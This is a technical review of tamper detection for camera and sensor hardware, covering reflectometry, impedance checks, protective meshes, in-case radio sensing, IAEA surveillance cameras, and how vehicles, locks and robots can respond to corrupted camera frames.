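Laboratory reflectometers are too bulky to build into a product. *A Bus Authentication and Anti-Probing Architecture Extending Hardware Trusted Computing Base* (Xu, Mauldin and colleagues, 2020) presents a version small enough to fit in an ordinary chip. The design uses the voltage steps in the normal data as test pulses, so the link can keep working during the measurement.

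The echoes are often weaker than the electronic noise. Instead of measuring their voltage directly, a simple comparator reports whether the signal is above or below a reference voltage. The noise makes each answer partly random, but the share of "above" answers, *p*, reveals the voltage:

V = V_ref + σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *Φ⁻¹* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the noise is 1 millivolt and 54% of the answers are "above", the signal is about 0.1 millivolts above the reference.

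The circuit repeats this at moments 11.16 picoseconds apart to build up the whole echo. A signal travels a total of 1.67 millimetres out and back in that time, so the circuit can locate a change to within about 0.84 millimetres.

Every wire also has tiny impedance variations from manufacturing, which give it a distinctive echo. The device records this echo at the factory or on installation and compares later measurements with it. Xu and colleagues used 8,192 measurements to test how well their prototype could distinguish six 25-centimetre wires on a circuit board.

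| Condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Room temperature | Below 0.06% |
| High-speed digital circuit nearby | 0.06% |
| Temperature varying from 23 to 75 °C | 0.14% |
| Vibration at 1 to 50 Hz | 0.27% |

These figures measure how well the circuit recognises a wire, not how often it detects a tap. For tampering, Xu and colleagues show individual examples in which the circuit detected a soldered wire, a replacement receiver chip of the same model, and a magnetic probe held close to the wire without touching it. The probe caused the smallest change but still exceeded the alarm threshold. The soldered wire left a permanent mark in the echo, even after the researchers removed it.

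A check takes at most 50 microseconds, so the device could make 20,000 a second. An error rate of 0.06% would then produce 12 false alarms a second. Averaging many checks would remove most of the random errors and should still reveal a soldered tap, because the tap stays in place, but it would not remove a steady shift caused by heat.

The design would need some changes to work on a camera link. The data travel from the sensor to the processor, so their echoes return to the sensor. To check the link, the processor would have to send its own pulses, perhaps in the gaps between image lines, much as *CAN Radar* proposes measuring in the pauses between messages. A camera's flexible cable may also bend in use, which could change its impedance more than vibration changes the impedance of a wire on a rigid board.

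### The power wiring of the whole board

Reflectometry covers only the wires it measures. Most implants need electricity, so Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, looked for changes in the wiring that powers the whole board. They probed unpowered boards and measured the wiring's impedance from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz.

An added chip acts partly as a small capacitor *C*, whose impedance falls as the frequency *f* rises:

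|Z| = 1 / (2πfC)

A tiny implant that has almost no effect on a board's impedance at low frequencies can show up at high ones. A board fails the test if its impedance curve differs from those of genuine boards by more than genuine boards normally differ from one another.

Zhu and colleagues used the method to separate five genuine Arduino boards from five with implants, and it made no errors with three or five measurement points. With only one point, its accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the point's position. The method also reacted when they removed one chip from an implant, even though that chip had a smaller package than any other digital chip on the board.

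Simulations of even smaller implants put the detection limit at 1.8 femtofarads of added capacitance, but the scaling described, one twenty-thousandth of a 0.9-nanofarad chip's capacitance, gives 45 femtofarads. Either limit would make the method very sensitive, but neither comes from a physical test.

An interposer that has its own battery or draws power from the data wires could escape this method completely. The method also requires someone to switch off the board and attach probes, so it suits a factory or a repair shop better than a camera in use.

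Checking for tampering during operation requires a measuring circuit that is already on the board. In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) put 32 measuring blocks on one of several chips in a shared package. Each block can draw current at a chosen frequency and measure how the supply voltage responds. Using these measurements, the researchers could distinguish a design with 129 connections between neighbouring chips from one with 133, a difference that stood in for tampering. They did not test a real probe or a cable to another part of the device.

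### Drift with age and heat

*ChipletQuake* uses delay sensors, which measure how far a signal travels through a chain of circuits in a fixed time. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) found that such a sensor can drift badly with age. They ran a programmable chip for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage to speed up ageing. The delay sensor's reading fell by 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4, while a ring oscillator, another common type of sensor, slowed by only 2.6%.

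More than three-quarters of each change happened in the first 100 hours. A manufacturer could therefore avoid much of the drift by ageing each chip before recording its baseline, though this would add time in the factory.

Temperature is harder to correct for. Cetin and colleagues placed 79 delay sensors across one chip and varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C. Some sensors ran faster when warm and others ran slower, so a single correction would not work for all of them.

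The device could regularly update its baseline to follow these changes, but an attacker might then shift it gradually until the device accepted a tap as normal. Cetin and colleagues recommend limiting how far the baseline can move and updating it only under trusted conditions. They also recommend checking that the sensors still work. During their test, the chip's built-in temperature sensor began returning a code for −273 °C, and no alarm went off.

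### Tamper resistance, evidence and response

An enclosure can delay an attacker, record the attack or react to it. These properties are easy to confuse because product descriptions often use "tamper-proof" for all three.

| Property | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Make access slow and difficult | Hard resin over the circuit board |
| Tamper evidence | Leave a mark for someone to find later | A seal that breaks when the case opens |
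| Tamper detection | Sense the attack as it happens | A switch under the lid |
| Tamper response | Act before the attacker succeeds | Automatic erasure of secret keys |

Tamper evidence works only if somebody inspects the device. Until then, a broken seal does not stop the model from using false pictures.

Key erasure works without anyone having to inspect the device. A camera that signs or tags its frames can erase its private key and current session key when someone opens it. The attacker then cannot produce valid signatures or tags, which helps only if the processor rejects frames without them.

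The simplest detector is a switch that opens with the lid. It is cheap, but an attacker can avoid it by drilling through another part of the case. More expensive devices wrap the electronics in a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A drill breaks a track or connects two of them, and a monitoring circuit detects the change. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) cites IBM's 4767 security module, which combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. The paper notes that meshes are costly to make, potentially brittle, and impossible to reseal once opened.

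### Why key erasure needs power

An attacker's obvious first move is to unplug the device, so the monitoring circuit needs a battery. The device also has to treat a loss of battery power as tampering, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off, which means that a flat battery triggers the same response as an attack.

Some covers avoid this problem by serving as the source of the key. Staat and colleagues describe a design by Immler and colleagues in which a mesh acts as a physically unclonable function. The device derives its key from the capacitances between the mesh's tracks each time it starts. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and the device can no longer reconstruct the key, so the key doesn't need to be erased.

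While the device is running, however, the key is in its memory, so the device still has to monitor the cover and erase the key if the cover changes.

Erasure also has to finish in time. In an attack called Chypnosis, which Cetin and colleagues review, the attacker lowers the supply voltage so quickly that the chip's clock stops. The erasing circuit needs that clock to run, so the secrets stay in memory. A circuit that clears the memory without the clock can prevent this, although a related attack can disrupt that circuit's timing by manipulating the temperature. Manufacturers should therefore test whether the keys are actually erased at low voltage and extreme temperatures, not only whether the alarm works.

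### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to surround everything it protects, which is hard when the device is large or awkwardly shaped. Staat and colleagues instead filled a metal case with radio waves. One antenna transmits and another receives, and anything that enters the case changes how the waves reflect between them.

Their laboratory analyser measured the received strength at 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz. For each frequency, they compared the current strength *H* with the reference *H₀*:

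d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²)

The result is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. If the strength doubles, *d* is 0.2. Averaging *d* over all frequencies gives a single score for the case.

A robot then lowered metal needles through pre-drilled holes. In an empty metal box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. The harder test used a working server, with moving fans and a processor that heated up and cooled down every few hours. Over ten days, the robot repeatedly inserted a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres deep.

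| Equipment | Holes at which it detected the needle | Time per measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory analyser | 114 to 116 of 117 | 0.25 seconds |
| Radio chips costing under $5 each | 90 to 108 of 117 | 0.7 seconds |

The team set the thresholds so that no legitimate measurement caused a false alarm. They also ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most during normal use, which clearly improved the laboratory analyser's results.

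The 117 holes were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Other parts were in a radio shadow and would need more antennas. The system was also less sensitive near the walls. In the empty box, it did not detect a 0.3-millimetre needle until the needle was about 10 millimetres deep. This is a serious limitation for a small camera, where most of the electronics may lie close to a wall. Higher frequencies might help, because the insensitive zone is roughly a quarter of a wavelength deep, which is 37 millimetres at 2 gigahertz and 4 millimetres at 20 gigahertz.

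Staat and colleagues tested only metal needles, but they suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle to carry a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less. A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a surface whose reflections the system can change electronically.

### Cameras that watch nuclear material

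The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses most of these protections together. Its safeguards programme has deployed more than 1,400 surveillance cameras to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a nuclear plant has permanent access to the building and may want to deceive the cameras.

The agency's newer cameras have a tamper-indicating housing and batteries that keep them running for long periods without outside power. Three layers of cryptography protect the data. A separate unit inside each camera contains the image sensor, critical electronics and secret keys, and actively monitors for tampering.

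*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, explains that safeguards cameras sign images close to the sensor, inside the tamper-indicating enclosure. An attacker therefore has to get through the enclosure to reach an unsigned image.

Inspectors also check the enclosures by eye. They seal other equipment and containers with numbered and electronic seals, as well as a simple copper-and-brass cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The cap dates from the 1960s and is still in use, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

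Where radiation is too strong for digital cameras, the agency uses analogue ones whose signals it cannot sign at the source. Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi (2014), in *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*, report that in 2013 the agency began testing a commercial chip that monitors the cable for changes. The chip could replace the specially made tamper-indicating conduits that would otherwise have to enclose the cable.

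Checks on the link and enclosure do not reveal a photograph placed in front of the lens. To detect one, Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing cameras so that they film one another, or projecting unpredictable spots of coloured light into the scene and checking that the spots appear in the camera's image.

The cost is reasonable for safeguards because each camera watches something extremely valuable and stays in one place for years. The agency's inspectors also already visit the sites, so they can examine a damaged housing and investigate an alarm. They spent over 14,000 days at about 1,300 locations in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or roughly 11 days at each.

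Tamper-detecting enclosures are poorly suited to cheap drones. A heavy enclosure shortens a drone's flights, hard landings could set off the alarm, and no inspector will check the seals. A tamper-detecting mesh with a backup battery could easily cost more than the camera it protects. Keeping the key inside the sensor chip and covering the connector with resin would be a more sensible use of money, though neither would stop a determined attacker with a laboratory.

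### Tampering before the baseline

All the measurements above rely on a trusted baseline. If someone fits an interposer before the device records its baseline, the device will treat the interposer as normal and might even raise an alarm when an honest repairer removes it. The risk is real. Staat and colleagues note that documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA intercepted equipment in transit and modified it.

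Recording the baseline at the factory protects against tampering during shipping but not against a dishonest factory. Recording it at installation is easier when the buyer chooses the camera, but any tampering earlier in the supply chain goes undetected.

A buyer can also compare the device with a genuine one, if available. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) removes the need for a trusted sample by estimating the correct impedance from the board's design files. The estimate has to allow for normal manufacturing differences, so a small implant could go undetected. It would also be wrong if the attacker had altered the design files.

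Small changes inside the sensor's circuits may be the hardest to find. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes implants in analogue sensor circuits and notes that a version with minimal component changes disturbs the impedance less than a larger one. Detecting even the larger version requires a trusted reference.

### Repairs and false alarms

Legitimate repairs also change the hardware. A new camera cable has its own echo, so the device needs a new baseline. Recording it calls for the same kind of authorisation as replacing a sensor.

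Impedance tests can also flag a genuine board as a forgery because its chips come from a different batch. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, two genuine boards with chips made at different times differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. Including boards from every batch in the baseline reduces these false alarms. Removing a chip and soldering it back had little effect, so the test is unlikely to flag a legitimate repair of this kind, but it would also miss an attacker who reprogrammed the chip before putting it back.

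The harm from a false alarm depends on how the device responds. Vibration from a passing lorry is a nuisance if it only makes a camera record a warning, but if it makes the camera erase its key, the camera is useless until someone installs a new key. If each camera erased its key by mistake once in ten years, an owner of 10,000 cameras would lose about three a day. Ten days of testing on one server cannot show that a system is reliable enough to trigger key erasure. A device on a vehicle could use a sensitive threshold to trigger further checks, and erase the key only after strong evidence such as a broken mesh.

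### Interference from outside the case

An attacker who uses radio interference may leave the hardware untouched. Jiang and colleagues' transmitter, for example, also disrupted cameras in sealed cases. The attack would have left the seals intact and would not have triggered a mesh designed to detect drilling.

Reflectometry may miss such an attack too. Xu and colleagues' circuit filters out signals that are not synchronised with the data, which prevents false alarms from nearby electronics but could also hide deliberate interference. The magnetic probe differed from such an attack because it changed the wire's impedance from close by.

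Radio sensing inside the case might do better, since jamming the receiver would trigger the alarm. But it might not respond to interference outside the frequencies it measures, or to a signal that enters through the power supply. The camera needs a detector that measures the disturbance directly, such as pixels covered to block light, to catch these attacks.

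## What the system does when a check fails

If the device uses a frame that fails a check, the model may act on false data, but if it rejects every suspect frame, an attacker can cut off its input at will, which is a form of denial of service. Spoiling a frame is much easier than forging one. The $40 transmitter that Jiang and colleagues built makes a camera lose lines, but gives the attacker little control over what the model then detects. If the device discards every damaged frame, the same transmitter can reliably cut off its camera input.

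Rejecting the frame is still usually safer, because a designer can plan for a missing picture, while a false one can lead to almost any decision. The severity of the response should depend on the check. A wrong authentication tag proves that the data changed, so the device loses little by discarding it. A statistical alarm is weaker evidence. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in a million, and a detector flags 97.3% of altered frames and 2.7% of genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 28,000 is then a real attack, so an alarm justifies skipping a frame but not an emergency stop.

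Even a correct alarm may not reveal the cause. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, notes that most methods for detecting sensor attacks can't distinguish an attack from a faulty sensor. The first response is usually the same, since a damaged picture is unusable either way, but the owner later needs to know the cause to decide whether to replace a cable or look for an intruder.

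### From a dropped frame to a full stop

Dropping a single frame does little harm. At 30 frames per second, the model waits another 33 milliseconds for the next one. A car at 100 km/h travels 0.9 metres in that time, and tracking software can predict where nearby objects have moved. The device needs a limit on how many frames it may drop in a row, or an attacker could keep the model waiting indefinitely.

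If only a few lines are missing, the device may be able to repair the frame. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-ESIA*, removed randomly chosen rows from 495 photographs and ran an image classifier on the results, with and without the colour stripes that lost lines cause. The stripes accounted for about 74% of the drop in accuracy, and the missing pixels for the rest. A receiver that left a gap for each lost line would prevent the stripes, and so avoid most of that drop before any repair. Jiang and colleagues urge manufacturers to follow the MIPI Alliance's recommendations for handling transmission errors.

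Kang and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with the median of its neighbours in a 3 × 3 block. This recovered some of the lost accuracy when damage was moderate, but less as more rows went missing, though they report the accuracies only in a graph. One likely reason is that this method can fill a missing row only if an adjacent row is intact. If half the rows are lost at random, a quarter of the missing ones have no intact row directly above or below.

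Repair can also hide an object. If an attacker removes the 25 lines that contain a distant stop sign, interpolation fills them with plausible background. A device should repair only isolated lines and treat a larger block of missing lines as an area with no data.

The system can also reuse the last good frame. That frame is genuine but out of date, so the error grows with the car's speed and the frame's age. After three frames at 100 km/h, a stationary object ahead is 2.8 metres closer than it appears.

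In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) tested a variant that replaces only the damaged area of a frame with the same area from a clean frame. They simulated paint, stickers and dirt on the lens in 500 driving pictures, then measured how many of the objects found in the clean pictures a detector could still find.

| Picture given to the detector | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Damaged, no repair | 58.8% |
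| Patched from a perfectly aligned clean frame | 96.7% |
| Patch misaligned by 2 pixels | 80.2% |
| Patch misaligned by 5 pixels | 66.5% |
| Patch misaligned by 40 pixels | 57.8% |

The best result is an upper limit, because the patch came from the undamaged version of the same picture. In a moving car, even a patch from the previous frame fits poorly. At 100 km/h and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a post 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side shifts about 5 pixels between frames.

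Choudhry and Das also tried filling large gaps with an AI image generator. The detector then found only 33.9% of the objects, and each picture took 8.6 seconds. They added a filter that rejects harmful repairs, but the version they tested compares each repair with the clean picture, which a deployed device does not have.

If the camera stays unusable, the device can rely on its other sensors, but voting between them becomes less reliable. A car with three sensors has no majority if one is unusable and the other two disagree. An attacker who can spoof only the lidar might therefore jam the camera first. The car should drive more cautiously as soon as it loses a sensor, even if the remaining ones agree.

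Slowing down reduces the harm from a wrong decision, but a car at 100 km/h needs about 9 seconds and 129 metres to stop at a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and it has to steer safely throughout. A stop may also be what the attacker wants, as it is for the robbers in Peri and Wool's scenario. A car with enough working sensors should slow down and continue to a safe place instead of halting in its lane.

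*Human Driver Temperament* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping with continuing to drive in 954 traffic simulations. The attacker flooded the radio channel that tells automated cars when a traffic light will change. Cars that kept driving on their own sensors ran red lights 1.7 times as often as they did without the attack, while cars that made a controlled stop showed no significant increase. The simulated cars could tell that a light was red only from the radio message, so the advantage of stopping might be smaller after a camera failure.

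Driving on also made nearby human drivers, especially aggressive ones, brake hard more often. Yet the attack reduced rear-end near misses, because cars that ran red lights no longer queued at them. A manufacturer that measured only rear-end near misses could wrongly conclude that the attack had made the junction safer.

Finally, the processor can repeat the handshake that proves the sensor's identity. This makes sense after repeated tag failures, which could mean that someone has replaced the sensor or that the two chips no longer share a key. It doesn't help against radio interference, because a genuine sensor passes the handshake even while its pictures are still damaged, so the device should clear the alarm only after a run of good frames. The device should also limit how often it repeats the handshake, or an attacker could interrupt the video by triggering it repeatedly. It must never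 respond to failed tags by accepting frames without tags, since an attacker could then switch off the protection by damaging a few frames.

The right combination depends on what the device does with the picture.

| Response | Car at speed | Face-recognition door lock | Surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the frame | A few in a row | Yes, the visitor can wait | Exclude it from automatic analysis but keep the recording |
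| Repair missing lines | Isolated lines only | No | For viewing only, with the original kept |
| Use the last good frame | For a fraction of a second | Never | No |
| Rely on other sensors | Yes, at reduced speed | A key or PIN | A second camera or a motion detector |
| Slow or stop | Slow first, then stop somewhere safe | Stay locked from outside | Alert a guard |
| Re-authenticate the sensor | In the background | Before the next attempt | After repeated tag failures |

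If a door lock reused an old frame after a failed check, it could let in a stranger based on a picture of the owner, the same result as a replay attack. The choice is easiest for a lock, which can stay locked because a short wait does little harm. It must still let people out, and its backup must also be hard to defeat. If the backup is a PIN as weak as 1234, a burglar could jam the camera and guess the PIN.

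A frozen picture from a surveillance camera would hide an intruder, so a loss of valid video should raise an alarm. But an attacker can trigger the alarm every night for a week and break in once the guard has stopped responding.

### Counting alarms over several frames

Requiring several alarms before a serious response removes many false ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote for their detector, which flags 2.7% of genuine frames in one of the sensors they tested. If errors in different frames are independent and *p* is the false alarm rate per frame, the probability of at least three alarms in five frames is

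10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With *p* = 0.027, this is about 0.019%, or one false alarm in 5,300 windows. A camera running at 30 frames per second fills six separate five-frame windows a second, so it would raise a false alarm about every 15 minutes. If the window moves forward one frame at a time, there are more chances for three errors to fall within one window, and the interval drops to about 5 minutes.

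The table compares stricter and looser rules for separate windows, assuming that the detector also misses 2.7% of attacked frames.

| Alarms required in five frames | Average time between false alarms | Fully attacked windows missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 0.019% |
| 4 | 18 hours | 0.7% |
| 5 | 134 days | 13% |

Three alarms in five would be enough for a car to rely less on its camera briefly. Under the same rule, a surveillance camera that runs all day would call a guard almost 100 times, so it needs a stricter rule.

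The vote also delays the response. The third alarm comes at least two frames, or 67 milliseconds, after the first attacked frame. If the detector misses two of the first five attacked frames, the delay is 133 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 to 3.7 metres during these delays.

All these figures are valid only if errors are independent, but interference often affects several frames in a row. If each disturbance lasts for a whole window, 2.7% of windows cause a false alarm whatever the rule, and the average time between false alarms falls from 15 minutes to about 6 seconds. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate of the complete rule on long recordings rather than calculate it from single frames.

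Alarms can also cluster after an attack. *A Model-Based Approach to Anomaly Detection Trading Detection Time and False Alarm* (2020) reports far more alerts in the seconds after an attack than in other attack-free periods, and proposes grouping the post-attack alerts into one alarm.

An attacker who knows the rule can avoid triggering it by altering only two frames in every five, which cannot produce three alarms unless the detector also flags a genuine frame. Whether this is enough depends on the attacker's goal. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, a patch that hides an object must make the camera miss it almost continuously to cause a collision, while misleading the software that tracks an object requires a less continuous attack.

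Adding up the detector's scores instead of counting alarms leaves a similar gap. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes a "zero-alarm" attack that holds the total exactly at the threshold. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) found that short windows respond faster, while long ones reveal more hidden attacks. A camera can use both a short and a long window. Over a one-minute window, a healthy camera with a 2.7% false alarm rate produces about 49 alarms, while the two-in-five attack produces more than 700.

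### Models that keep working on damaged pictures

A car that needs 9 seconds to stop may have only damaged images to guide it while it brakes, so some researchers have tried to make the model less sensitive to interference.

Colour stripes in camera pictures can severely reduce a driving model's accuracy. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, AAAI 2025) added simulated stripes to about three-quarters of 10,000 driving pictures and left the rest undamaged for comparison. On motorways, a model called HybridNets found vehicles with a mean average precision of 0.741 in undamaged pictures, 0.576 with up to 6 stripes and 0.208 with 13 to 20. The score for finding the drivable part of the road fell less, from 0.915 to 0.790, but in some pictures a model marked the lane for oncoming traffic as drivable. The study did not test any defences.

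In *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gave three object detectors extra training on 700 pictures with 1 to 20 simulated stripes at random positions, then tested them on 300 others. For comparison, they gave the same detectors extra training on the undamaged pictures. The scores are again mean average precision.

| Detector | No attack | Attack | Attack, after training on undamaged pictures | Attack, after training on striped pictures |
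|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

DETR regained less than half of what it had lost. Most of Faster R-CNN's small gain also appeared after training on undamaged pictures, so the stripes contributed little to it. The abstract's claim of recovering "up to 91% performance" refers to YOLOX on a stricter measure, by which the model had kept 79% of its accuracy before the extra training.

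The team had to convert ordinary photographs into estimated raw frames before adding stripes, and the conversion alone typically reduced accuracy by 5% to 20%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the detectors learning to handle the conversion. The team also does not report how well the retrained detectors worked on undamaged pictures.

Robots add another difficulty, because each wrong movement changes the camera's next image. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into robot movements. They retrained the models on a mixture of normal data and six simulated camera attacks. The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks completed, averaged over four sets of tasks, for two attacks of medium strength. The first adds colour stripes, and the second removes a fifth of the picture's rows and fills the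 space with rows from elsewhere.

| Model | No attack | Stripes, before and after retraining | Missing rows, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 42.6 → 61.6 | 4.2 → 15.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 95.7 → 96.4 | 74.6 → 93.2 |
| pi0 | 94.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 83.8 → 91.2 |
| pi0-fast | 85.5 | 83.6 → 84.1 | 80.8 → 82.3 |

Retraining lowered task success on undamaged input by a few percentage points, to 73.7% for OpenVLA and 91.8% for pi0. It helped OpenVLA-OFT a great deal on tasks with missing rows, but OpenVLA still failed most of those tasks.

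These faults may also do more harm on real hardware than in simulation. On a real robot arm, stripes cut pi0-fast from 10 successes in 10 attempts to none, although they had barely affected it in simulation. With missing rows, all four models failed every attempt. The real-arm test used a different task and only an hour of training data, which may explain part of the gap. Lu and colleagues report no test of the retrained models on the real arm, so whether retraining helps there is unknown.

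A designer can put a second model in front of the robot's model to restore corrupted images, without retraining the robot's model. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, simulated random black lines over half of each image. The robot model π0.5 completed 90% of its tasks with clean images, 2% with the lines and 87% after restoration. A smaller model, SmolVLA, fell from 43% to 0% and recovered only to 3%. On another set of tasks, SmolVLA fell from 58% to 20.6% and recovered to 32.2%, but restoration also lowered its success with clean images from 58% to 47%.

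The restoration model was trained on the same kinds of damage and sets of tasks that the team used in the test, so the impressive result for π0.5 is evidence only about familiar damage in familiar scenes.

Restoring the camera image may also come too late. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) explains that a robot's model can reach situations its training hardly covered, where errors build on one another. A robot that has knocked over a cup may therefore need a separate recovery procedure even when its camera works again.

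None of these studies tested damage optimised against the defended model. Kang and colleagues; Zhang, Cheung and colleagues; and Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues placed the damage at random, while Lu and colleagues used preset patterns. Such tests show how a model performs under accidental interference or an attack that isn't aimed at a weak spot.

A skilled attacker can choose more damaging stripes. Jiang and colleagues searched for stripe patterns that hid a chosen object, and *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes a simulator that adjusts the position and width of each stripe to do the most harm to an object-tracking model. A fair test of a retrained model would repeat that search against it, and the model's accuracy would probably be lower than the figures above. An interposer can also insert images other than stripes, such as a forged stop sign, and training on stripes gives little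 reason to expect protection against them.

A more robust model should therefore never silence the alarm. Its best use is to help the car steer while it slows down.
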